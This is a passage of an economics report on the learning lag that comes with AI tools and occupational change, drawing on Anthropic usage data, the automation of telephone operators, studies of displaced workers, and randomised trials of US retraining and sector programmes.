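Companies that sell AI models have far more data on practice than any experiment does. For its March 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with those who had signed up more recently. The longtime users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. However, longtime users bring different tasks to Claude, and the gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow kind of task. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

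These controls don't account for users who quit. Somebody who signed up a year ago, got poor results and stopped using Claude doesn't appear in the data, so the remaining longtime users would look better than newcomers even if nobody had learned anything. Early adopters may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It would need to follow the same users from their first week, including those who quit, to measure how much they improve.

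Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Experienced users may write clearer requests and say when an answer is right, which could make success easier for a model to recognise without making it more common. The published numbers provide no obvious way to estimate the size of this effect.

Still, the gap is a rough measure of how much there is to learn. Anthropic reports that longtime users have a 10% higher success rate in relative terms, so newcomers fall about 9% short of them. If this gap were all due to learning, and if users were fully proficient after six months, a newcomer would lose about 9% of 26 weeks, or a little over two weeks. This estimate is biased upward because unsuccessful users leave, but it could still be too low if people keep improving after six months or learn to take on more valuable work, which a success rate doesn't measure.

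Office workers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, may have been learning for longer than that. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff who had received Microsoft's Copilot in May 2024. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists rated its usefulness at 0.42 late that year and 1.09 the following spring. Their ratings for ease of use also rose, while administrators' hardly changed. Few people answered both surveys, though. Copilot also had eight updates during the study, so the scientists may have been rating a better product.

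In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, sessions by apparent novices met the strictest test of success about half as often as those by people with intermediate skill or better. Skill here means knowledge of the task's subject, so an accountant who has never written a program but knows exactly which rules it must apply counts as an expert. The study therefore doesn't show how quickly people learn to use Claude Code.

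Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions and intermediate users in 91% or 92%, with little further gain for experts. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, software professionals met the strictest test of success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations met it 29% of the time. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of the software professionals.

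So a claims handler who wants a program that flags suspicious invoices probably doesn't need to become a programmer first. But the people in the study had chosen to use a coding agent, so colleagues who avoid such tools might do worse.

Since Claude rated both expertise and success, a session that went badly for reasons unrelated to the user's expertise could easily make the user look like a novice. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The strictest measure of success is less prone to this problem than the others because it requires firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. But the user's explicit approval also counts as evidence, and Anthropic suggests that this may be why managers scored slightly higher than software engineers.

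### Training and time to practise

Employers could test whether training shortens the learning period by giving everyone the tool and training a random half. Most trials so far have instead measured the combined effect of the tool and a little encouragement. They typically encourage one group to use AI and give the other no access to it, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

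Researchers are starting to test the training itself. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026), registered in May, is a trial of training and nudges that focuses on employees who have AI tools but haven't made them part of their work. In another registered trial, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology company gave AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff. The trial's planned outcomes include how many people take up the tools and what they learn afterwards, but it again compares staff who have the tools with staff who don't.

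In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had students study a technical subject on their own, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. Students' ability to get useful answers out of the model, filter them and check them predicted who improved, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving students a map of the subject's main concepts made their results less unequal. Anand and Idan infer from these results that employees should get short training in these skills, but they didn't test such training.

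This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that knowledge of the subject matters most. Both may be right, because Anand and Idan's participants had come to learn a subject and probably differed much less in what they knew than Claude Code users do. Checking an answer also takes some knowledge of the subject, so the two skills are hard to separate. But if Anand and Idan are right, experienced staff can't rely on experience alone, and some will need help with the tool.

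Employees also need time to learn a new tool. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company. The two developers in each pair worked in the same team and had the same AI tool, but one used it much more than the other. When the tool failed, frequent users tended to try again in a different way, whereas infrequent users more often gave up. Many developers said that managers expected them to work faster because they had AI, which left them no time to learn how to use it. Miller and colleagues call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". One developer's organisation set aside three to five days per semester for learning, and other developers took a day on their own initiative.

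These interviews can't establish that lack of time caused the low use, particularly since the two people in each pair shared a manager. But they do give an idea of how unevenly people practise. Over eight weeks, the typical frequent user worked with the tool on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six. If proficiency takes 100 hours of practice and both spend two hours on the tool each day they use it, the frequent user becomes proficient in about three months and the infrequent user in almost a year and a half.

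In a representative US survey from November 2025, many workers considered AI training important, while a significant share of employers offered neither the tools nor training in them (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026, *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*). Workers at these employers haven't started learning, and the delay before they start may well be longer than the learning itself. That delay depends more on employers' decisions than on how fast people learn.

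### How long the lag is

A reasonable estimate is that workers who have a tool and use it regularly lose between two weeks and three months of full-time output while learning it. The low end comes from the gap between new and longtime Claude users, and the high end from new weavers on three looms. The loss is probably near or below the low end for tools that only suggest text, judging by the call-centre agents' quick gains. It may be near the high end for supervising several AI agents, but the evidence for that is mostly an analogy with looms. Reaching full proficiency takes much longer in calendar time, from a few months to a year and a half.

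Even a short lag matters if enough people have to learn at once. In the insurance office, AI automated 40% of the tasks, but all ten employees had to learn the system. At that ratio, automating 10% of the economy's remaining tasks in a year would require a quarter of the workforce to learn new tools. With h at one quarter, the formula gives a loss of about 1% of effective labour for a lag of two weeks and 6% for a lag of three months. The loss would be larger if new models kept making skills obsolete before people had finished learning them.

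## How long it takes to move to a different occupation

Changing occupation takes longer than learning a tool because workers have to find a new employer and can use less of what they already know. The extra time depends mainly on skill specificity, the degree to which skills from one kind of work are useless in another. If skills weren't specific at all, displaced workers would only have to find a vacancy. The more specific skills are, the closer those workers are to starting as beginners.

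### Measuring the distance between occupations

One way to measure skill specificity is to compare what people in different occupations do all day. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, used a German survey that asked about 30,000 employees in each of four rounds which of 19 tasks they performed. For each of 64 occupations, they calculated the share of men who did each task. For example, 91% of teachers taught or trained others, while 88% of bakers manufactured, produced or installed things. They then defined the distance between occupations A and B as

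distance = 1 − Σ aⱼbⱼ / √(Σ aⱼ² × Σ bⱼ²)

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the shares of workers in A and B who perform task j. The distance is 0 if both occupations use the tasks in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no task in common.

Here is an example with three broad tasks and invented shares:

| Occupation | Analysing information | Dealing with people | Manual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 80% | 70% | 10% |
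| Complaints adviser at a bank | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Electrician | 30% | 30% | 90% |

With these shares, the claims handler is 0.03 away from the complaints adviser and 0.49 away from the electrician. In the German data, the closest move was between paper processing and printing, at 0.002, and the farthest was between banking and unskilled construction work.

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the job histories of more than 100,000 German workers from 1975 to 2001. People moved to near occupations more often than they would have by chance, and they moved shorter distances as they gained experience. Skills also seem to carry over better between near occupations. Among university graduates, the correlation between wages before and after a move was about 0.37 for the nearest tenth of moves and about 0.15 for the farthest tenth.

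Gathmann and Schönberg estimate that a graduate who loses a job after ten years in an occupation takes a wage cut of about 12% after a near move and 30% after a far one. Near and far are the 10th and 90th percentiles of distance among the moves people made. In their 2008 draft, they calculated these figures from the estimated value of different kinds of experience, not by averaging the losses of people who made such moves. The underlying estimates use workers whose plants had closed, which excludes people who left for a better offer. Gathmann and Schönberg consider the losses a lower bound because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the new occupation suits the worker less well.

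The measure also ignores the direction of a move, which matters for learning time. The distance from hospital porter to surgeon is the same as from surgeon to porter, though only the move to surgeon takes a decade of study. Direction seems to matter a lot for wages too. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, report a finding by Neffke and co-authors that displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did.

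### What displaced workers lose

Studies of plant closures and mass layoffs show how displaced workers do when most of them get no special help. These studies usually compare the workers' earnings with what they would probably have earned if they had kept their jobs. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) cite several that together show average earnings and wages 10% to 15% below the expected level fifteen years after displacement. One of these, a well-known early study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), also found larger losses in regions where employment was growing slowly.

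The earnings loss combines several things that affect growth differently. Reading that figure as a learning time would imply, absurdly, that people need more than fifteen years to learn a new job.

The learning lag, τ, includes the time a person spends out of work, when they produce nothing, and the time they need after being hired to become as productive as they will get. Some losses are permanent because the new work suits the person less well. τ excludes these losses, since including them would wrongly imply that the person will eventually catch up.

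Earnings losses probably overstate how much less productive displaced workers become once they have a new job. Neffke and colleagues mention that these workers may have worked for a firm that paid better than others. If two firms get the same work out of someone but one pays 10% more, a worker who has to move from the higher-paying firm to the other loses income, but the economy produces as much as before.

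Earnings that recover over time are more informative about learning. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimate that young American men earned 18% less than expected just after displacement and 9% less five years later. Some of this recovery may come from moving to better employers, but it suggests people take years to regain their lost earnings.

Older workers do worse on nearly every measure. In the research that Manning and Aguirre review, their earnings losses are more than twice those of younger workers, and people aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find another job than people aged 35 to 44. They are also less likely to retrain, move house or change occupation. They have fewer years left to benefit from learning something new, so this may be a sensible choice for many of them.

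The evidence on education is contradictory. One study in the review found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, while high school dropouts lost only 3%, which would make sense if graduates had more specific skills to lose. But a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

### The telephone operators

Most workers in these studies lost their jobs because their employer was in trouble, and many could look for the same job elsewhere. When a machine takes over a whole occupation, that option mostly disappears. The best-documented case is that of American telephone operators.

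In 1920, one of the most common jobs for American women was telephone operator, connecting calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network that let callers dial numbers themselves. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, and the timing varied even between similar places. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in 1939.

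Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to estimate what happened to the operators and to the young women who would have followed them into the job. They used family trees from a genealogy website to link women's census records, because women often changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to find in later censuses. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

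Ten years later, the operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had switched. This accounts for more than half of the displacement in that age group. The effect on the employment of younger operators was smaller and less certain. If their city had switched, operators of all ages who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

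The next generation did much better. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, but the share of young women with a job didn't measurably change. More of them became secretaries, typists or waitresses. The typical pay of their occupations was only about 1% lower. The employment estimate isn't quite precise enough to rule out a fall as large as the number of operator jobs lost.

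The next generation avoided most of the damage because they could choose what to learn after the operator's job had disappeared. Older operators had spent years on a skill that was now almost worthless, and many of them didn't learn another, even though typists did similar desk work for about the same pay.

The censuses are ten years apart, so they can't show how quickly individual operators recovered, but a government survey of 78 displaced operators, published in 1933, gives some idea. A year after losing their jobs, 18 worked for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, mostly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed for a while and then earned less than before. The remaining 27, about a third, were in neither group. If women had kept finding work at that rate, the average time out of work would have been about eleven months.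 But the Depression probably made it harder to find work, and some of the 27 may not have been looking.

Demand for young women's work was strong in these cities. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Where demand was weaker, as in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, automation hurt young women's employment more. Operators had also made up only about 2% to 3% of working young women at any one time, so other occupations had to absorb relatively few people. AI could affect a much larger share of workers, and it is already good at much of the office work that women took when they could no longer become operators.

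### Incumbents who move and newcomers who train

The operators' story suggests that an economy can adjust to a new technology in two ways. People who already have jobs can move to different occupations, or new generations can train for different work. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) built a model in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* to work out when an economy relies on each.

The model economy has two kinds of work. A new technology makes one kind more productive, and employers there offer higher wages. People who already have jobs compare what they could earn in each. Those whose skills are nearly as useful in the growing work move immediately, but those who would be much less productive there stay, even though the wage per unit of work is higher. Young people choose their skills before they start working, so they consider wages over their whole careers, and more of them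 train for the growing work. As they replace retiring workers, employment shifts toward that work and its wage advantage shrinks.

The model expresses this in one equation. For a generation that entered the labour market in year g, the percentage change in the supply of workers to the growing work, relative to the rest, is

x = η·ω + ψ·q

Here ω is the current percentage change in the relative wage, and q is the sum of the future wage changes that the generation expected when it entered, with distant years given less weight. The parameter η measures how readily people change occupations with the skills they already have, and ψ measures how strongly newcomers respond when they choose what to learn.

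When skills are highly specific to an occupation, η is low and few existing workers move. Employers in the growing occupations therefore stay short of people and keep paying more, which gives young people a stronger reason to train for that work. Adjustment then depends more on newcomers, who arrive slowly. Adão and colleagues assume that about one worker in 36 retires each year and is replaced by a newcomer.

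We used their equations to make our own calculation of how long this takes. With η at zero and their values for the other parameters, about 7% of the remaining adjustment happens each year, so half of it takes ten years and 90% takes 33 years. If η is very high, almost all of the adjustment happens at once, because incumbents in the model need no time to move. We can therefore use the model to see who adjusts, but not how long incumbents who move take to learn their new occupation.

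Adão and colleagues used census data on men to compare how employment changed in the occupations that new technology favoured during two periods of American history. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for factory occupations. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand for occupations such as scientists, managers and instructors.

| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | Information technology, from 1980 |
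|---|---|---|
| Employment in favoured occupations | Rose quickly by 1920 | Hardly changed until after 2000 |
| Relative wages | Changed little | Rose quickly in the 1980s, then fell back |
| Workers aged 30 to 64 | Moved in almost as much as the young | Hardly moved in |
| Task distance from other occupations | Smaller | Larger |

Wages in these occupations rose about two decades before employment did. If computers had simply spread slowly, the two should have risen slowly together. Moving was probably no easier in 1900, since a factory job often meant leaving the countryside for a city. The measure of task distance is weaker evidence, because it applies modern descriptions of occupations to 1900. Adão and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that task distance explains the whole difference between the two periods.

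In an extension of the model, some older workers can choose their skills again after the technology arrives, as young people do. This speeds up the adjustment, much as a higher η does. The extension doesn't show whether retraining programmes can make this happen in practice.

### Which transition AI resembles

Adão and colleagues end by asking whether AI will be more like manufacturing or more like information technology, but don't answer. Their earlier working paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (2020), concludes that transitions are especially slow and unequal when the innovation favours cognitive work. This doesn't settle the question for AI, because AI can take over cognitive work as well as make people better at it. How slow and unequal the transition is will depend on how different the growing occupations are from the shrinking ones.

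The best argument for a fast transition is that AI may reduce the skill jobs require. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and include it in a model of how American workers choose occupations and build up skills. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, less skilled workers can compete for jobs that were previously closed to them, and changing occupations becomes easier because newcomers have less to learn. Current workers in this scenario gain the equivalent of a 15% to 45% rise in lifetime wages, after accounting for the costs of adjusting.

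These gains depend on people using AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adopting it, the rise in average wages fell from 28% to 0.3%. The inputs are also uncertain because language models rated how far AI could simplify, automate or speed up each task.

The same model gives a reason to expect a slow transition. In it, administrative occupations shrink considerably, while construction and manufacturing become more important. If many office workers had to become builders, their moves would be among the farthest in the German data, where banking and unskilled construction work are at opposite ends.

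For people who move between office jobs, AI probably resembles manufacturing after 1900, but for office workers who have to take up physical work, it probably resembles information technology after 1980. Faster AI progress makes moves to very different occupations more common, because AI may automate a worker's old occupation and similar ones at about the same time.

A fast takeoff would also leave little time for the workforce to adjust by taking in new workers. If one worker in 36 retires each year, newcomers make up only about 13% of the workforce after five years. Existing workers would have to make nearly all of the moves between occupations, even if their skills were specific to the jobs they already had. If workers over 30 weren't moving into the occupations where AI had raised wages, that would be an early sign of trouble.

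### How many exposed workers could move

Manning and Aguirre tried to estimate how well American workers could cope if AI took their jobs. They scored 356 occupations based on how much money workers could easily draw on, how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, how densely populated its local labour markets are, and how many of its workers are 55 or older. They then compared these scores with a measure of AI exposure. This is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that language models could do or help with, so exposed workers won't necessarily lose their jobs.

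The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with scores above the median, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in the lowest-scoring quarter. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work. These figures are from the latest dated version, 9 January 2026. The undated abstract of Manning and Aguirre's book chapter covers only 300 occupations and gives 34.7 million, 23.9 million and 3.3 million for the same three groups.

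About 70% of the workers most exposed to AI are comparatively well placed to move to a different occupation. Web designers and marketing managers score near the top. Insurance claims clerks are among the other 30% or so, and their occupation scores higher than those of only 30% of American workers.

Exposed workers' high scores are a good sign for their living standards, but weaker evidence that they would learn quickly. They score well largely because they have savings. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings help people get through unemployment and wait for a suitable job, which could lengthen their time out of work.

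The scores are also relative, so half of all workers score above the median no matter how hard it is for everyone to move. They reflect today's economy, in which a financial analyst's skills resemble those of many other well-paid occupations, but many of these occupations are exposed to AI too. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that workers with transferable skills could have quite different options if AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once.

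### A range for the learning lag

In the formula hτ/(1 + hτ), the lag is measured in months of full output lost, as with tool learning. The table converts these findings into that measure for a near and a far move. The initial shortfalls come from Gathmann and Schönberg's wage estimates, and the five to seven years for a far move are based on the recovery times in Manning and Aguirre's review. The times out of work and the two years for a near move are rough assumptions. We also assume that the gap closes steadily, so it averages half its initial size.

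| | Near move | Far move |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of work or in full-time training | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Initial shortfall in the new job | 12% | 30% |
| Time until the shortfall is gone | 2 years | 5–7 years |
| Output lost in the new job | 1.5 months | 9–13 months |
| Total lag (τ) | 4–7 months | 15–25 months |

A reasonable range for τ is therefore about four months to two years, compared with two weeks to three months for tool learning. In calendar time, people take between two and eight years to become fully productive. The lag could be shorter if much of the wage loss comes from losing an employer that paid well. It could be longer for occupations that require a licence or a degree, because few displaced workers in these studies became nurses or engineers.

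If AI automated 10% of the remaining tasks each year and everyone affected had to change occupation, a four-month lag would reduce effective labour by about 3%, compared with the 17% already calculated for a two-year lag. The loss should be smaller, because many people will keep their jobs and do more of the tasks that remain. If only one in five of them had to change occupation, even a two-year lag would reduce effective labour by about 4%.

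These figures leave out people who stop working for good, as many of the older telephone operators did, and assume that everyone who wants to move can find a place to train and work.

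## What retraining programmes achieve for displaced workers

Most displaced workers in those studies had to move into a new occupation on their own. Governments could pay for courses to speed up that move, and Anthropic calls this the most popular policy option for dealing with AI's disruption of the labour market. A course helps growth if it shortens the learning lag, τ, or brings back people who would otherwise have stopped working. Trials of American programmes suggest that the average course does almost nothing to shorten the lag and brings back a small number of people, though a few courses do much better.

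### How to measure what a course achieves

Comparing workers' earnings before and after a retraining course can overstate the benefit of the course. People tend to sign up for training when their earnings are unusually low, and many of them would soon have found work anyway. Economists call this fall in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip. Suppose a claims handler loses a job, earns very little for several months, takes a six-month course and then finds decent work. If we compare earnings before and after the course, we count the whole recovery as a benefit of the course, even if the claims handler would soon have found work without it.

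Randomised trials avoid this problem by drawing lots among the applicants. Researchers then compare everyone who got an offer of a place with everyone who didn't. Both groups went through the same dip and both wanted to train, so any later difference in their average earnings should come from the offer, apart from chance. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Average earnings | Year before | Year of the course | Second year | Third year |
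|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an offer | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,500 | $23,000 |
| Without an offer | $12,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| Effect of the offer | $0 | −$5,000 | +$500 | +$1,000 |

In the third year, people offered the course earn $11,000 more than they did before it. But people who weren't offered it also earn $10,000 more, so the offer raises earnings by only $1,000.

Retraining lowers people's earnings in the year of the course. They can't work full-time while they are in class, and many put off looking for a job until they finish, while those who missed out on a place are already looking. Economists call this the lock-in effect, and it can make a useful course look harmful if researchers stop collecting data too early. The economy also loses what some of the trainees would have produced in those months. In the example, people offered a place are still $3,500 behind after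 three years, and at a gain of $1,000 a year they need another three and a half years to catch up.

A trial's result is an average over everyone who was offered a place, including people who never attend. If half of them attend and nobody in the control group trains, an average gain of $1,000 means that those who attended gained $2,000 on average. In practice, some people in the control group find a similar course elsewhere. The trial then measures how much better the programme is than what was already available, so a small effect doesn't mean that adults can't learn a new occupation.

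Trials also overstate the programmes' benefits because they don't measure the effect on other applicants. If a trainee gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have got, the trainee gains but total employment doesn't rise.

### The average programme

The most thorough recent review of these trials, by independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff, combines the results of 56 randomised US studies. According to Anthropic, which published the review in August 2026, offering someone a place in a training programme raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government got back more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

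Fain (2026), in *No-Regrets Bets*, a newsletter from the news site Work Shift, gives slightly lower averages from the same review, about 2 percentage points and $800 a year. The courses lasted six months on average and mostly prepared young people and people on low incomes for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, had essentially no effect. Roodman and Massenkoff left out apprenticeships and community colleges, which matter a good deal for displaced workers.

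Other reviews find effects of a similar size. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, a 2022 review of 40 programmes for unemployed workers, estimates that they raised the chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points. Programmes did better if they included on-the-job training or had private partners.

The reviews agree less about timing. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) summarised more than 200 evaluations of programmes for the unemployed in many countries. Average effects were close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after the programme ended, particularly for programmes that taught skills. In the American trials, by contrast, The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026) finds that programmes that were mainly training raised employment by 2.8 percentage points in the second year and 1.7 in the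 third to fifth. A machine wrote that article, so the numbers need some caution. If they are right, people who were not offered a place partly catch up with those who were.

We can convert these gains into months of work, the unit for the learning lag. Raising employment by 2.5 percentage points for five years adds 0.025 × 60 = 1.5 months of work per person, while the fading pattern adds about one month. We then have to subtract the work lost during the course. If a six-month course lowered employment by 20 percentage points while it lasted, which is a guess, participants would lose an average of 1.2 months of work. The gains and losses would roughly cancel out over the first five years, and the average course would leave τ about the same.

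The effect on unemployment is small too. If AI displaced a million people and all were offered retraining, 20,000 to 30,000 more of them would have jobs than without it. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced many workers.

### People who have lost a good job

Most of the people in these trials were poor, and many had little work experience, so almost any steady job was an improvement for them. But a claims handler who becomes a nursing aide probably earns much less than before.

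Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan write in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* that most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, and a smaller part from time out of work. A course that quickly gets people into entry-level jobs therefore does little about their main problem. According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff warn that even the best programmes aren't designed for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to get back to their old incomes.

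The main federal training programme has separate funding for low-income adults and for "dislocated workers", who have usually lost a stable job. In two states where economists compared trainees with other participants, training led to moderate gains for low-income adults over three years, but not for dislocated workers. The programme then operated under the Workforce Investment Act, which Congress replaced in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA).

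Displaced workers who go to college seem to earn more eventually, but not at first. Leung and Pei (2023) used Ohio records to compare unemployed people who enrolled in college with similar people who didn't. Those who enrolled earned less for the first two years, then about 6% more in the third and fourth. The people who enrolled weren't chosen at random, so they may have been more ambitious than those they were compared with. College is probably a more important route than the federal training programme. Between 2004 and 2011, nearly 88,000 people in the Ohio data enrolled in public colleges after a layoff, while 27,000 trained through the programme.

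The most encouraging evidence on displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of imports or because their employer moved the work abroad. It paid for training, gave people an income while they trained, and helped with job search and the cost of moving house.

Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares about 300,000 workers who applied to the programme in groups. For each group, a government investigator decided whether foreign trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators approved many more applications than others, and which one a group got was largely luck, so admission was almost as good as assigned at random. Workers who got in gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't. They were both more likely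 to work and better paid, though this advantage shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year.

The average gain of $5,000 a year for ten years is several times the gain in the typical trial, perhaps because income support allowed people to take longer courses and wait for a suitable job. But only a minority of eligible workers used the programme, and those who would never have applied might have gained less. The programme stopped admitting new groups in July 2022, when its legal authority ran out.

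Roodman and Massenkoff call the evidence on the programme limited, but think the approach is worth trying for people who can be shown to have lost their jobs because of AI. This could be hard to show. If an insurance office bought an AI system, lost a contract and laid off four people in the same month, an investigator would have to decide whether the AI system or the lost contract caused the layoffs.

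Trade Adjustment Assistance also offered wage insurance, which paid some older workers part of the difference if their new job paid less than their old one. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, cite evidence that wage insurance may raise employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run. It makes it easier for people to accept a lower-paid job now and learn there, instead of staying out of work while they take a course.

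### Sector programmes

A few programmes, called sector programmes, have much larger effects than the rest. Each trains people for jobs in one industry where employers are short of staff. Local employers help decide what to teach and often take trainees as interns, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. Graduates have therefore learnt what particular employers want and may already know some of them.

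Per Scholas trains low-income adults for jobs in information technology. Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* describes two randomised trials, with 1,143 people in total, in which the course raised annual earnings by about 15%. One trial followed people for two years and the other for ten. Year Up, a year-long, full-time course, prepares people aged 18 to 24 for work in information technology and financial services. Social Programs That Work also reports a trial with 2,544 people in which Year Up raised earnings in the seventh year by 30%, or $8,251.

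The gains from sectoral training come sooner than those from college. MIT News' *How sectoral employment training can advance economic mobility* summarises several trials in which earnings rose substantially in the year after training and stayed higher in every trial where researchers kept tracking participants. Participants gained mainly by moving into better-paid jobs, which is closer to what displaced workers need than a slightly higher chance of finding any job. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* also argues, based on the trials, that the approach is cost-effective over time.

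However, The Stochastic Parrot reports that Per Scholas and three other programmes accept only about one applicant in five. The trials are still valid, because they draw lots among people who have already passed the screening, but this means we know very little about what the courses would do for everybody else. If a programme raises earnings by $8,000 for the fifth of applicants it accepts, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain per applicant is $1,600.

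These programmes have also been hard to copy. In WorkAdvance, four organisations, including Per Scholas, ran courses based on the same model between 2011 and 2013. The research organisation MDRC enrolled 2,564 people in its evaluation. Earnings rose in some of the programmes in some of the first three years. After seven years, only Per Scholas stood out, according to Arnold Ventures' *Workforce Training Programs That Deliver*. An earlier attempt to copy the Center for Employment Training, a successful programme in San Jose, California, also had disappointing results.

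So copying a programme's written model doesn't seem to be enough. Roodman and Massenkoff think it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to judge which skills a region needs. A new organisation can copy the timetable and course materials in a few weeks, but it won't yet have employers, such as a manager at a local bank, who have hired its graduates before and trust it to send good ones.

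Year Up is more encouraging because its trial covered eight cities and Straight Talk on Evidence calls the effects remarkably robust across them. But one organisation ran all eight sites, and both Per Scholas trials took place at a single site in the Bronx. Opening new branches of a good organisation may be easier than getting others to imitate it. Roodman and Massenkoff recommend testing this by rapidly expanding a leading programme for a specific group of workers and measuring the results.

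AI could also undermine the programmes that have worked best so far. Year Up and Per Scholas train people for junior jobs in technology and finance, where AI can already do many of the tasks. We can't tell from the trials whether the same approach would work as well for electricians or nurses. Employers in those fields would still know which skills they lacked, but workers usually need more than a year to qualify.

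### Training and exposure to AI

A course that raises earnings may not help for long if it leads to another job that AI is about to take over. Two groups of researchers have used records from the US Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) to track which jobs participants end up in, and their conclusions at first seem opposite.

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matches each worker who had trained to a similar worker who had only received help with their job search. The two had worked in occupations with similar exposure to AI. The researchers argue that who gets training is partly a matter of luck, because caseworkers decide it.

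In the August 2025 version, which covers 2012 to 2023, trainees from the half of occupations more exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the similar workers they were matched with. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. People who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained $1,040, which was 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. Nearly all the gains came from the most recent years, when employers were short of workers.

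The latest version adds data for 2024, and its findings for exposed workers are more positive. Hyman and colleagues now report that these workers' gains rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to new courses in skills that are useful alongside AI. In the earlier version, they put more weight on the tight labour market. Both explanations could be right, since it's easier to get into an unfamiliar occupation when employers struggle to find experienced workers.

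A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, or about twelve times the average in the randomised trials. That difference is suspiciously large. In the August version, the researchers included only people with earnings in each of the three quarters before the programme and the three after it. This left out trainees who couldn't find work, whereas a trial counts them. Caseworkers may also have picked people who were likely to do well anyway, based on qualities the records don't show. And three quarters is too short to tell whether the gains last.

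Hyman and colleagues also created an AI Retrainability Index, which ranks occupations by how many of their workers move into jobs that are both better paid and more exposed to AI. In the August version, between 25% and 40% of occupations counted as "AI retrainable". Requiring higher pay is sensible, because otherwise retraining might seem successful just because firms in exposed fields were hiring more. But a high score may not be a good guide to the future, because AI can do many of the tasks in these better-paid jobs. As AI improves, their pay could fall or the jobs could disappear.

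Jacobs and Canedy are much more pessimistic. They examined about 23 million WIOA participation periods that began in 2017 or later, and scored participants from −1 to 1. Half of the score depends on the change in their wages, and the other half on whether their new occupation involves less routine work, both mental and manual. Somebody who returns to the same occupation at the same wage scores 0.

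The median score was 0.01. Among people with adequate records, 27% stayed in the same occupation and 45% returned to the same industry. Positive scores came mostly from higher wages, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the increase was recovery from unusually low earnings (the Ashenfelter dip). They also had to exclude people who found no job afterwards, so the true results are probably worse. A random tenth of the data should contain about 2.3 million periods, but only 22,972 had records complete enough to score.

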